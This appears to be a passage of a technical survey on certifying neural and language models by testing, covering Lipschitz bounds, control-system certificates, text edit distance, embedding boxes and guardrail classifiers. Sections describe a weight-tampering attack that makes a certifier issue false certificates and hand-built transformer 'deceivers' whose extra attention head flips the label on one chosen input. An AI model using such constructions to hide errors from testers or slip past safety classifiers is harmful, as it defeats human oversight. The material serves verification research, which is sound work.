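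Local bounds can be much smaller. Luo and colleagues' 2025 bound includes the slope of the softmax at the actual input, which is close to zero when nearly all of a token's attention weight is on one other token. But a certificate for a region must use the largest value of the bound in that region, including at inputs where the weights are more evenly spread.

Other researchers have changed the attention layer. One design replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance, which makes the Lipschitz constant finite, though it still grows with sequence length. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* describes a transformer whose output has a constant of 1 with respect to one token when the others are fixed, and a finite constant with respect to the others. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

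### Transformers trained with an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues tested how much accuracy a transformer loses when its Lipschitz constant is kept below a bound throughout training. They removed layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each token vector and can amplify small changes without limit. They also scaled down the dot products in attention, which gives the layer a Lipschitz constant of 1 as long as its inputs stay within a fixed size. In each skip connection, they replaced the plain sum with a weighted average, so that a block with a constant of 1 keeps the total at 1. After every training step, they scaled down any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a chosen cap.

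A small transformer trained on Shakespeare predicted the next token with 60% accuracy and had a Lipschitz bound below 2. The table gives the results for larger models with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text.

| Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8, hard cap | 10^105 | 34.8% |
| 8, soft cap | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| 8, normalisation | 10^134 | 36.2% |
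| 16, normalisation | 10^264 | 39.5% |
| Ordinary model, no cap | none | 39.4% |

The model with a cap of 16 matched the ordinary model's accuracy, but it used four times as much training text. Its Lipschitz bound of 10^264 is too large to be useful for certification. With a slack of 0.05, even a model with a single input would need 10^265 tests.

The true constant is probably far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, so the network operates far from the worst case the bound allows for. This evidence comes from samples, so it can't replace an upper bound. Newhouse and colleagues used the simple method of combining the layers' constants and left tighter methods to future work. Their results therefore don't show whether an accurate language model must have a large constant or whether the bound is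 very loose.

### Certificates in two to four dimensions

Working certificates of this type come mainly from control engineering, where a system may have only a few variables. An early tool, ModelGuard (Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021), checks whether a system's recorded behaviour is consistent with a model that has unknown parameters, such as the starting position. The recording is consistent with the model if some parameter setting reproduces it to within a tolerance ε.

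One such setting proves consistency, but proving inconsistency requires ruling out every setting. A test that deviates from the recording by D > ε rules out all settings closer than (D − ε)/L to the tested one, so larger deviations rule out more settings. The simplest version works through a uniform grid and counts each test as ruling out one cell, however large its deviation. The probabilistic version draws settings at random and uses the size of each deviation to calculate a lower bound on the share of the parameter region ruled out. This bound holds with a chosen probability. Calculating the share exactly would require checking all the balls of ruled-out settings for overlaps, which becomes slow for large samples.

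Carpenter and colleagues tried both versions on neural-network models of three systems. The grid sizes in the table follow from their parameter ranges and constants, assuming a slack of one tenth of the tolerance.

| System | Unknown parameters | Lipschitz constant | Tests in a full grid | Average share ruled out by random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car on a hill | 2 | 3.47 | 3 million | over 90% |
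| Simulated underwater vehicle | 4 | 64 | 330 million | over 80% |
| Model racing car | 3 | 64 | 200 billion | about 60% |

At the measured speeds, the full grids would take about seven seconds, 27 minutes and 25 days. The racing car has fewer unknowns than the underwater vehicle but needs the largest grid because its parameters cover a far larger region.

The tool proved consistency for 20 of 40 recordings of the car on the hill, 21 of 36 of the underwater vehicle and 55 of 88 of the racing car, taking less than half a second for each. Ruling out most of the parameter region was too slow to do while the system was running. Carpenter and colleagues suggest treating a recording as suspicious if the tool hasn't found a matching setting after a short time. On the racing car, an alarm based on this rule would have sounded three seconds before a crash.

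*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) certifies that a controlled system never leaves a safe set. A barrier function gives each state a number that is at most zero inside the set and positive outside. If every state in the set moves to a state in the set at the next step, a system that starts in the set stays there forever. The tester checks a slightly stronger condition at finitely many states and uses Lipschitz constants to show that the original condition holds at the rest.

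Deep inside the set, the barrier value can rise a long way before it reaches zero, so the tests can be further apart. Mulagaleti and Del Prete divide the set into layers by barrier value and calculate a spacing for each layer, as in the shell count for labels. Their example has two state variables, a barrier function with a constant of 1.6854 and a system with a constant of 1.4325. In the strictest of three settings, the required radius around each test grows from about 0.003 at the edge of the set to about 0.04 in the innermost layer. Using 32 layers reduced the number of tests from 2,788,210 to 273,676, and the check succeeded in 15 seconds. In the most lenient setting, 11 layers reduced the number from 2,064,837 to 111,581.

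This certificate depends on the system's Lipschitz constant of 1.4325. For systems like this one, Mulagaleti and Del Prete suggest estimating the constant as the largest slope among many sampled pairs, which they acknowledge is a lower bound on the true value. They do not say how they obtained 1.4325. If the true constant were 10% higher, the tests would have to be about 7% closer together for the proof to hold.

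### Limits on sampling reachable states

An engineer can also use sampling to find which states a system can reach after a time T, by starting it from many random states in a given set and recording where it ends up. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) ask how many runs it takes to locate the whole reachable set to within a distance r. If the system's rate of motion has Lipschitz constant L, the distance between two starting states can grow by a factor of up to e^(LT), so this factor serves as the Lipschitz constant of the map from starting state to final state.

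They prove that the number of runs grows as (e^(LT)/r)^d, apart from a logarithmic factor. The upper bound requires a starting set without thin spikes and a distribution that gives every part of it enough probability. The lower bound states that, for some system and starting set that meet these conditions, every method based on independent random runs fails with probability greater than δ if the number of runs is below

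(e^(LT) R / r)^d · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2^(d+1),

where R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. For L = T = R = 1, r = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 210 runs in two dimensions and 1.3 billion in eight. Doubling the time to T = 2 multiplies the eight-dimensional figure by e^8, or about 3,000.

In a two-dimensional test system with L = 1, Liu and colleagues used between 300 and 300,000 runs, and the error shrank roughly as the theory predicts. They also simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints, which have four, six and eight state variables. By their fitted rates, halving the error takes about 12 times as many runs in four dimensions and 65 times as many in eight. The lower bound doesn't cover methods that choose each starting point after seeing earlier results, so they also tested one. With that method, halving the error takes about 7 times as many runs in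 four dimensions and 23 times as many in eight.

### Rounding error

All these proofs treat the model as a function of real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are, so the program that runs has no useful Lipschitz constant.

Murray examined a certifier that does its own calculations exactly and has a computer-checked proof of correctness. It accepts an input if the input's margin exceeds the Lipschitz constant times the required radius. Murray found that, for three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, the certifier accepted some inputs even though another input within the required radius received a different label. These failures occurred only at radii between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6, far below any radius of practical interest. A 32-bit search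 at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3 found no failures among the certified test images. In 16-bit arithmetic, failures occurred at radii of up to about 0.009.

An attacker who can change the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes the smaller digits that carry the signal. The altered model still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier accepted 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the standard radius that received a different label. The same attack on a classifier for colour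 photographs produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

Murray's repair keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the scores at any input within the radius. The margin has to exceed the score change allowed by the Lipschitz constant plus this rounding bound, so the new method certifies fewer inputs. The loss is small for every tested model except the one for colour photographs, where measuring the rounding error in higher precision before deployment recovers most of it. The check still takes milliseconds per input. The proofs cover fully connected networks whose activations add no rounding error, such as ReLU, but not those with smooth activations such as the sigmoid.

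In the covering certificate, a rounding error of up to a counts twice because it affects both the tested and the untested input, whereas a measurement error affects only the tested input and counts once. The bound becomes η + Λρ + 2a. In the running example, a rounding error of 0.025 uses up the entire slack, so no number of tests can certify the model.

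## Why the argument fails for text

One test of a greyscale image certifies a whole neighbourhood of images, because each pixel can change by a small amount. Text has no comparably small changes, because a language model processes it as a list of tokens, and the smallest edit replaces, inserts or deletes one token. The Hamming distance counts the positions where two texts of equal length differ, so any two different texts are at least 1 apart.

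### A constant that always exists

Every function on a finite set of texts has a Lipschitz constant. If two models' scores lie between 0 and 1, such as the probabilities they give to the answer "yes", the deviation between them also lies between 0 and 1, so it changes by at most 1 from one text to another. Since different texts are at least 1 apart, Λ = 1 is a valid Lipschitz constant for every pair of models.

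The covering bound therefore remains true. In the running example the slack is 0.05, so the permitted radius is 0.05/1 = 0.05 substitutions. A ball of that radius contains only the tested text, so the only cover is the complete list of texts. The theorem then guarantees only that testing every text reveals the largest deviation.

A better argument can't reduce the count if the tester knows only that Λ = 1. The deviation could be 1 on a single text and 0.05 on every other. The jump of 0.95 stays within the limit, and only a test of that exact text would reveal it. A Lipschitz constant rules out such spikes for continuous inputs, but Λ = 1 allows them here because neighbouring texts are a full unit apart.

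### How many texts there are

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, texts of 20 tokens. A tester who knew that the deviation changed more slowly could skip some of them. Suppose it changes by at most 0.1 per substitution and the slack is 0.3, six times the running example's. The radius is then three substitutions. About 1.4 × 10^17 texts lie within three substitutions of a given text, so a cover needs at least 10^94 / (1.4 × 10^17), or about 7 × 10^76, tests.

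Fixing the last three tokens and testing every combination of the other 17 gives an upper limit, because every text is then at most three substitutions from a tested one. The table gives both limits for several radii.

| Radius, in substitutions | Texts within the radius of one test | Tests needed, at least | Tests that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10^94 | 10^94 |
| 1 | 10^6 | 10^88 | 2 × 10^89 |
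| 3 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^76 | 8 × 10^79 |
| 10 | 2 × 10^52 | 5 × 10^41 | 10^47 |
| 17 | 9 × 10^82 | 10^11 | 10^14 |

A fast computer could handle only the last row. With a slack of 0.05, a radius of 17 requires the deviation to change by less than 0.003 per substitution. Since no two of these 10^94 texts are more than 20 substitutions apart, the deviation could then vary by at most about 0.06 across all of them. So the covering argument is feasible only if the deviation hardly depends on the text.

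Increasing the radius brings no benefit unless it reaches the next whole number. Halving Λ from 1 to 0.5 doubles the radius from 0.05 to 0.1 substitutions, but each ball still contains only the text at its center.

### Small neighbourhoods can be listed

A tester can certify the neighbourhood of a single prompt by testing every prompt in it. A 20-token prompt has 20 × 49,999 = 999,980 single-token substitutions. If the model passes on all of them, the certificate is exact and needs no Lipschitz constant. Adding all single-token insertions and deletions brings the total to about two million.

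Two substitutions at once can fall on any of 190 pairs of positions, which gives about 5 × 10^11 texts. At 1,000 tests per second, testing all the single substitutions takes 17 minutes, all the double ones 15 years, and all the triple ones about 4.5 million years.

If each token has only ten synonyms, a tester could check all 200 single, 19,000 double and 1.14 million triple replacements in the prompt. But replacing any number of the tokens gives about 7 × 10^20 texts, which is too many to list, even for one sentence.

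These counts assume that one run reveals the model's score. If the model returns only sampled text, the tester must estimate its behaviour from repeated runs. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) describes a method that replaces one token, samples 40 responses to the original prompt and 40 to the altered one, and measures how far apart the two groups are. At 40 responses per prompt, testing a million neighbours takes 40 million responses and gives only an estimate for each neighbour.

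### A boundary without intermediate points

A path between two continuous inputs with different labels must pass through a point where the margin is zero. In text, one substitution can take the margin from 0.6 to −0.4, so there may be no text with a margin at or near zero. The natural replacement for the boundary is the set of pairs of neighbouring texts with different labels.

Pairs of texts that differ in one token but have different labels exist whenever both labels occur. If two 20-token texts have different labels, one can be turned into the other by changing one token at a time, and the label must change in at least one of the 20 steps. Repeated halving finds such a step in at most five tests, but finding every pair requires searching the whole list of texts.

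Changing a single word of a text should often change the answer. Inserting "not" into "I would recommend this film" reverses the opinion, and replacing "before" with "after" in "take the tablets before meals" changes the instruction. Replacing 7,919 with 7,917 turns a prime number into a composite one. But replacing "film" with "movie" should change nothing, although the Hamming distance is the same as for the other substitutions.

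The boundary band is much less useful for text. A model can have large margins on both sides of a label change, so a small margin no longer identifies the inputs where a small edit could change the label. Two models can still disagree only where both margins are at most 2ε, because the proof of that rule doesn't use a distance. However, the tester has no way to establish ε for all texts.

### Parity and majority

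For some functions, every input is on the boundary. The standard example is parity, which gives a string of bits the label 1 if it contains an even number of ones and 0 otherwise. Flipping any bit changes the count by one and so changes the label. A chain of negations is similar, since each added "it is not true that" reverses the meaning.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* using an input's sensitivity, which is the number of its bits that change the label when flipped individually. Under parity, flipping any bit changes the label, so every 20-bit input has sensitivity 20 and a label radius of less than one flip, however the model computes its score.

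A majority vote, which gives label 1 if more than half of the bits are ones, behaves very differently. With 20 bits, only inputs with 10 or 11 ones are one flip from the other label. They make up 352,716 of the 1,048,576 inputs, or 34%, and the rest have sensitivity zero. With 1,000 bits, the share falls to 5%, and most inputs are many flips from the boundary, much as they would be in a continuous space.

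A function can have low average sensitivity even when all its inputs are next to the boundary. For example, a function that returns the first bit of its input has sensitivity 1 everywhere, so its average is well below the roughly 3.5 of a majority vote on 20 bits. But every input has a neighbour with the other label, because flipping the first bit changes the output.

The number of tests needed depends on what the tester already knows about the model. Suppose the tester knows that the model computes the parity of some fixed group of the 20 bits. Testing the 20 inputs that contain a single 1 then identifies the group, which certifies the model completely even though every input is on the boundary. An assumption about which functions the model could be computing can therefore reduce the number of tests needed, as a Lipschitz constant does for continuous inputs.

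### Certifying against a list of candidates

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) shows how much depends on the candidate rules. It argues that AI systems meant to reason should be correct on every input, a goal known as exact learning, and illustrates the difficulty with a model that compares two whole numbers. One candidate rule answers "yes" if the left number is at least as large as the right, and the other only if it is larger. The rules differ only when the numbers are equal, and flipping a single bit of any such input can change the first rule's answer to "no".

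Two random 20-bit numbers are equal about once in a million draws, so a model with the wrong rule is still right on 99.9999% of random pairs. A theorem of György and colleagues implies that any learning method given fewer than about 524,000 random examples fails to identify one of the two candidate rules with probability at least one in four. A tester who can choose the input and knows that these are the only candidates needs just one test, with two equal numbers. György and colleagues note that if a neural network might follow some other rule, the tester may have to try all 2^40 pairs, about 10^12.

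The class of functions that a model of a given size can compute is larger than a pair of candidates but smaller than the set of all functions. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, study how many tests such a class requires. They define an exact certificate for a target function as a set of inputs, labelled by the target, such that any function in the class that matches those labels also matches the target on every other input. The certificate size is the number of inputs in the smallest such set.

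One of their examples has a short certificate. The target gives label 1 if exactly one of the n bits is a one, or if all of them are. A circuit of two threshold gates computes it. A threshold gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value. Testing the inputs with 0, 1, 2, n − 1 or n ones is enough to rule out every circuit of at most two threshold gates that computes a different function. For 20 bits, that is 232 inputs out of about a million.

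### What one extra gate can hide

If the model might have a third gate, the same target needs all 1,048,576 tests, because one gate can output 1 on any chosen input and 0 on every other. For the pattern 1, 0, 1, the gate outputs 1 when x₁ − x₂ + x₃ is at least 2, which is true only for that pattern. If this gate feeds into the output gate with a weight larger than all the other weights combined, it forces the wrong label on the chosen input and leaves the other labels unchanged.

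Back de Luca and Fountoulakis call these altered circuits deceivers. There is one for each of the 2^n inputs, and testing an input can rule out only the deceiver that is wrong on it, so ruling out all of them takes 2^n tests. A deceiver is the discrete counterpart of the bump in the covering proof, but the limit it satisfies is on the number of gates rather than the slope.

The theorem holds for every target that a threshold circuit of a given size and a depth of at least two can compute, once the class allows one more gate. Other functions in the larger class may still be easy to certify. In any finite class, at least one function can be certified with at most about log₂ N inputs, where N is the number of functions in the class, because a tester can repeatedly pick an input on which the remaining candidates disagree and keep the smaller group. However, this may not be the function the tester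 wants to certify.

The number of extra gates needed to hide an error depends on the kinds of gate available. If each gate reads only two inputs, recognising a long pattern takes many gates, so k extra gates guarantee a certificate size of only about 2^(k/4), up to a limit of 2^n.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar result for transformers that use a simplified form of attention, in which each position averages the values at the highest-scoring positions. One extra attention head in the last layer and six extra numbers in each token's vector are enough to build a deceiver for every input. The extra numbers mark whether each token matches the chosen pattern. The new head scores mismatched positions higher than matching ones, so if there is any mismatch, it averages only over mismatched positions and outputs 0. If every token matches, it outputs 1, and the model's last step then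 overrides the label.

This result does not cover the softmax attention of ordinary language models. The proof constructs the deceivers by hand and shows that a tester who knows only the architecture can't rule them out. A tester who can also read the weights has more information, and training may rarely produce such models. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether trained models are easier to certify than the worst case.

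### Allowing some mistakes

Even if a certificate tolerates a fixed number of mistakes, long inputs still require too many tests. Suppose a certificate for 20-bit inputs may leave up to 100 mistakes undetected. The first 12 bits divide the inputs into 4,096 blocks of 256, and one extra gate can force a single label throughout any block. One of the two labels is wrong on at least half of the block, so forcing that label creates a deceiver with at least 128 mistakes. Ruling out all 4,096 deceivers takes at least one test in each block, or at least 4,096 tests. For 100-bit inputs, the same allowance of 100 mistakes requires at least 2^92 tests, about 5 × 10^27.

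If a fixed share of mistakes is tolerated, the number of tests needed for circuits and transformers of moderate size grows only polynomially with the length of the input, not exponentially. But the guarantee is weak, like a mass certificate in which every input is equally likely. For 100-bit inputs, an error rate of 1% allows about 10^28 wrong answers. For 20-token texts, it allows about 10^92. Since nearly all strings of random tokens are meaningless, the model could stay within that error rate and still be wrong on every sentence a person would write.

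### Isolated errors in trained networks

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also looked for hard-to-find errors in networks that nobody had tampered with. They trained small transformers, with about 205,000 parameters each, to decide whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct. During training, the networks also learned to predict the carries and digits of the sum. A network counted as finished only when it made no mistakes on two fixed checks, each with up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. For every pair, the checks included the correct sum and every version of it with one bit flipped, so all the inputs were on the boundary of the specification.

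The researchers then tested the finished networks on a quarter of all possible pairs, which they had kept out of training and both checks.

| Bits per number | Test examples | Networks with errors, out of 150 | Median errors in those networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 163,840 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 |

Most networks made no errors, and the others were wrong on very few inputs. At 12 bits, the median faulty network failed about one test in four million. No two of the ten faulty networks at 10 bits shared an error, and 40 of the 44 at 12 bits had no errors in common with one another. A test set built from one network's known failures would therefore do little to certify another.

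Ten well-chosen examples could expose all ten faulty networks at 10 bits, but choosing them requires already knowing where the errors are. A tester sampling at random would need 3,010,601 of the 3,145,728 examples for a 95% chance of catching all ten. It helps to concentrate on examples where the sum is correct or has one of its top three digits flipped, because this group contains 90% of the error locations at 10 bits and 80% at 12 bits. But one of the 12-bit networks had no errors in that group, so sampling there could not have caught it.

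In binary addition, even a small mistake makes the answer wrong, and these networks are much smaller than language models. The experiment is still direct evidence that ordinary training can leave errors on isolated inputs, even when a network passes all of hundreds of thousands of tests.

### Are real models smoother than the worst case?

A defender of the covering argument can reply that real language models don't behave like parity, and there is good evidence for this. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that transformers trained to fit random labels on bit strings learned much less sensitive functions than LSTMs did. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads its input in sequence. Sensitivity rose in both types during training. According to *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), a transformer can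 fit a sensitive function on long inputs only with weights so finely tuned that a slight change greatly increases the error.

In a related result, Kövér and colleagues prove that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random initial weights almost surely has low sensitivity on at least a polynomial number of them. In their experiments, most inputs had sensitivities near zero, both before and after training. But a polynomial number is a vanishing share of the 2^n inputs of length n, so the theorem alone allows high sensitivity on almost all of them.

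Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026) state in *Entropy-informed Decoding* that minor edits and paraphrases change a language model's next-token probabilities only modestly. Their method, which explores more continuations where a model is uncertain, needs an assumption of this kind. To check it, they made small random changes to the vectors that represent the tokens in 100 prompts from mathematics, coding and science benchmarks. They compared the shift in next-token probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the change in the log-probability of the model's original continuation. The fitted slope was 0.04, and 95% of the individual ratios were below about 1.5.

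This is weak support for a worst-case certificate. The experiment altered vectors, not words, and the altered vectors need not correspond to any text. The ratio also measures how strongly a continuation depends on the next-token probabilities, not how far one edit can move those probabilities. Finally, a certificate depends on the largest ratio, and the gap between 0.04 and 1.5 shows that a typical value is a poor guide to the extremes.

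*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the average change in a model's output over a set of small edits from the largest change. As with deviations, the largest change can be big even when the average is small. If one of a prompt's million single substitutions moves the score by 1 and the rest leave it unchanged, the average change is one millionth.

Even if the model were proven smooth, certifying it would take too many tests. With a limit of 0.1 on how much its output can change per token substitution, and a generous slack, texts of 20 tokens still required 7 × 10^76 tests.

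A bias toward smoothness can also lead a model to learn the wrong rule. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies transformers trained on inputs with random errors. For many functions of a few bits, the rule that best predicts the labels from the noisy inputs is less sensitive than the true rule, and a transformer's bias toward low sensitivity leads it away from the true one.

The same conflict arises when the reference is a specification of correct answers. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair* that in programming and formal mathematics, changing one token can turn a correct solution into an incorrect one. Suppose the specification assigns 1 to a valid proof and 0 to the same proof with one symbol changed, while the model's score can change by at most 0.1 per substitution. The model's smoothness then forces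 it to deviate from the specification by at least 0.45 on one of the two texts, so it fails a tolerance of 0.1.

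## Distances that try to restore the argument for text

The covering argument is almost useless for text because any two different texts are at least one edit apart. To try to restore it, some researchers measure distance between the vectors a model assigns to tokens or sentences, since these vectors can be arbitrarily close together. Others keep edit distance and build models whose scores provably change little with each edit.

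### Moving to embeddings

A language model assigns each token a vector called its embedding, and other programs turn a whole sentence into a single embedding. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words or sentences with similar meanings. Embeddings are points in a continuous space, so balls, Lipschitz constants and decision boundaries apply to them as they do to images.

Covering that space with tests is still infeasible. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, a text of 20 tokens becomes a point in 81,920 dimensions. With the running example's constants, covering the unit cube in that many dimensions takes 20^81,920 tests, or about 10^106,580. Only about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens exist, so testing every text would take far fewer tests than covering the space.

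Verification programs avoid this count by computing limits on the output over a whole region at once. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network and updates them layer by layer. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, then 2x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 2. If the lower limit on the margin is positive after the last layer, the label is the same throughout the region. The limits are always valid, but they can be loose because the method doesn't account for how the numbers depend on each other. For example, it places x₁ − x₁ between −1 and 1, although the value is always 0.

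A certificate for a region of embeddings holds for a set of texts only if the region contains the embedding of every text in the set. This is easy to arrange for synonyms. For each position in a sentence, Jia and colleagues (2019) drew a box around the embeddings of all the words allowed there. A single calculation then covers every combination of synonyms, even when there are too many to list.

Boxes don't work for arbitrary edits. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) points out that if any one character may change, the box at every position has to be large enough for every character. Together, the boxes then contain all texts of that length, not only those that differ in one character. Insertions cause a different problem, because an extra word near the start shifts every later word by one position and so changes nearly all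 the vectors. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) examines an earlier method that certifies small shifts and reorderings of word embeddings, but whose certified radius, measured in edits, is zero for any text longer than two words.

### Regions with hardly any sentences in them

A valid region can still contain almost no text, because most vectors are not the embedding of any sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, call this the embedding gap and study it with two measures. Verifiability is the share of regions for which a verifier can prove that the label is constant. Generalisability is the share of a collection of reworded sentences whose embeddings fall inside the regions. Small cubes around single embeddings were easy to verify but contained few of the rewordings. Larger cubes contained more of them but were harder to verify.

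Their classifiers decide whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, or whether a query is medical. Each classifier is a two-layer network that takes 30 numbers per sentence, so it is small enough for an exact verifier to check.

One way to get regions that contain more text is to build each region from sentences. A program takes a sentence such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and makes six variants, for example by dropping or repeating a word. The region is the smallest axis-aligned box around the seven embeddings. Rotating the box to line up with the directions in which the sentences vary most makes it smaller. If a box contains a known sentence of the wrong class, an algorithm moves one side inward just far enough to exclude it, choosing the side that loses the fewest wanted sentences. When a box has to hold many different sentences, splitting them into clusters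 and drawing a box around each cluster leaves out more of the empty space.

Casadio and colleagues found that these boxes were more verifiable and more generalisable than plain cubes, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape. Training the classifier on the worst points inside such boxes improved verifiability further.

The generalisability measure counts only machine-generated rewordings and assumes that they keep the original meaning, which they sometimes don't. Vicuna, a chatbot, rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the other party is human. If a certified box contains the second sentence, the verifier has proved that the classifier misclassifies it.

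These certificates also have limited use for a new sentence. To check whether the sentence lies in a certified box, a program has to compute its embedding, and running the small classifier on it then takes almost no extra work. The certificate would help with sentences that nobody has embedded yet, but nothing guarantees that those fall inside the box. Synonym boxes avoid this problem because they include every permitted word by construction.

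A tester can avoid the gap by using only real texts. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, replace words in a sentence with their neighbours in embedding space and run the model on up to 1,000 variants. They then fit a normal distribution to the model's confidence in its second choice, and use it to estimate, but not certify, how often the label would change. They sample because exact methods don't scale. One method that counts violations exactly failed to finish within 24 hours on some aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have only around 300 neurons.

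### Guardrail classifiers

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied rotated boxes to guardrail classifiers, which screen a language model's traffic for harmful content. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier turns a prompt into a vector x, computes a weighted sum w·x + b, and converts that sum into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function. It flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

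The verification covers only the step from x to the score, so it is exact and very fast. The weighted sum is lowest at the corner of the box that takes the lower limit for each coordinate with a positive weight and the upper limit for each coordinate with a negative weight. The sigmoid function is increasing, so if the score at this corner is above the threshold, the classifier flags every vector in the box.

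Kezins and colleagues built the boxes from 10,000 toxic prompts, using either one box for all of them or several boxes for clusters. They tried a balanced threshold, which trades off missed prompts against false alarms, and a strict one, which is low enough to catch all 100 toxic prompts in an evaluation set. The last two columns of the table come from a separate calculation with a fitted distribution.

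| Classifier | Balanced threshold | Strict threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 prompts | Modelled share flagged, balanced | Modelled share flagged, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.003 | 80% | 80% |

Verification failed for all three classifiers, with one box or several and at both thresholds. A single box around all 10,000 prompts was bound to fail, because some of those prompts already score below the thresholds. Running the classifier on the prompts would have shown this without a verifier. When the failing corner isn't the vector of a known prompt, nobody can tell whether any text produces it, because the vector can't be turned back into text.

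The boxes can also miss new toxic prompts. A box built from 9,900 prompts contained 83% of 100 held-out toxic prompts for GPT-2, but only 23% for Llama. Kezins and colleagues conclude that representations of harm are more spread out in the larger model, but the number of dimensions alone could explain much of the difference. In any one coordinate, a new prompt has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of falling outside the range of the 9,900 earlier ones. If the coordinates were independent, a new prompt would fall inside all 4,096 of Llama's ranges only 44% of the time, compared with 86% for the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2.

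Kezins and colleagues calculated the modelled shares by fitting a mixture of normal distributions to the toxic vectors. A weighted sum of normally distributed numbers is also normally distributed, so a formula gives the share above the threshold. But this is a share of the fitted distribution, which can differ a lot from the share of actual prompts. At the balanced threshold, BERT flagged 86 of the 100 toxic evaluation prompts, compared with a modelled share of 55%, and Llama flagged all 100, compared with 80%. A random sample of prompts would support a mass certificate without a fitted distribution. At the strict threshold, BERT's false alarms also rise from 6 to 59 out of 100 harmless prompts.

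A similar bound exists for the last step of a language model, which turns a vector summarising the context into next-word probabilities. In *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings*, Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If two contexts have vectors a distance D apart, the divergence between their next-word distributions is at most 2LD, where L is the length of the longest word vector. They use the result to improve estimates for rare words with information from similar words, not for certification. A certificate for text would also need a proof that similar texts get nearby context vectors, and that proof would have to cover the attention layers, which have no global Lipschitz constant.

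### A toxicity classifier that forgets disturbances

A certificate can cover every step after the word embeddings if the classifier is simple enough. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, certifies a small toxicity classifier that reads one word embedding uₜ at a time and keeps a short list of numbers, its state xₜ. Each word updates the state by

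xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ.

After the last word, the score is a weighted sum of the state and the last embedding, and a positive score means "toxic".

Suppose every number in every embedding may shift by up to δ. Let a be the largest row sum of absolute values in the matrix A, and b the same for B. Each step multiplies the existing uncertainty in the state by at most a and adds at most δb. After T words, the uncertainty is at most

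δb · (1 + a + a² + … + a^(T−1)).

If a is below 1, the total never exceeds δb/(1 − a), however long the text is. Such a system is called contracting because the effect of a disturbance shrinks at every step. Thapliyal adds a training penalty that pushes a below 1.

The experiment used online comments of up to 64 words, embeddings of 32 numbers and a state of 8 numbers. The penalty lowered *a* from 1.091 to 0.999. The table shows the share of correctly classified comments that received a certificate.

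| Permitted shift, δ | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

With a = 0.999, the sum approaches 1,000δb as the text gets longer, which is a weak bound. But after 64 words the sum is only about 62δb, compared with about 2,900δb for a = 1.091, so for these comments the benefit comes mainly from keeping the terms from growing over 64 steps.

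The condition a < 1 is sufficient for certifying a classifier but not necessary, although Thapliyal describes it as the exact dividing line between classifiers that can be certified and those that can't. For example, if the only nonzero entry of A is a 2 that feeds the second state number into the first, then a = 2, yet any disturbance disappears after two steps. The model trained without the penalty also has a > 1 and still gets some certificates.

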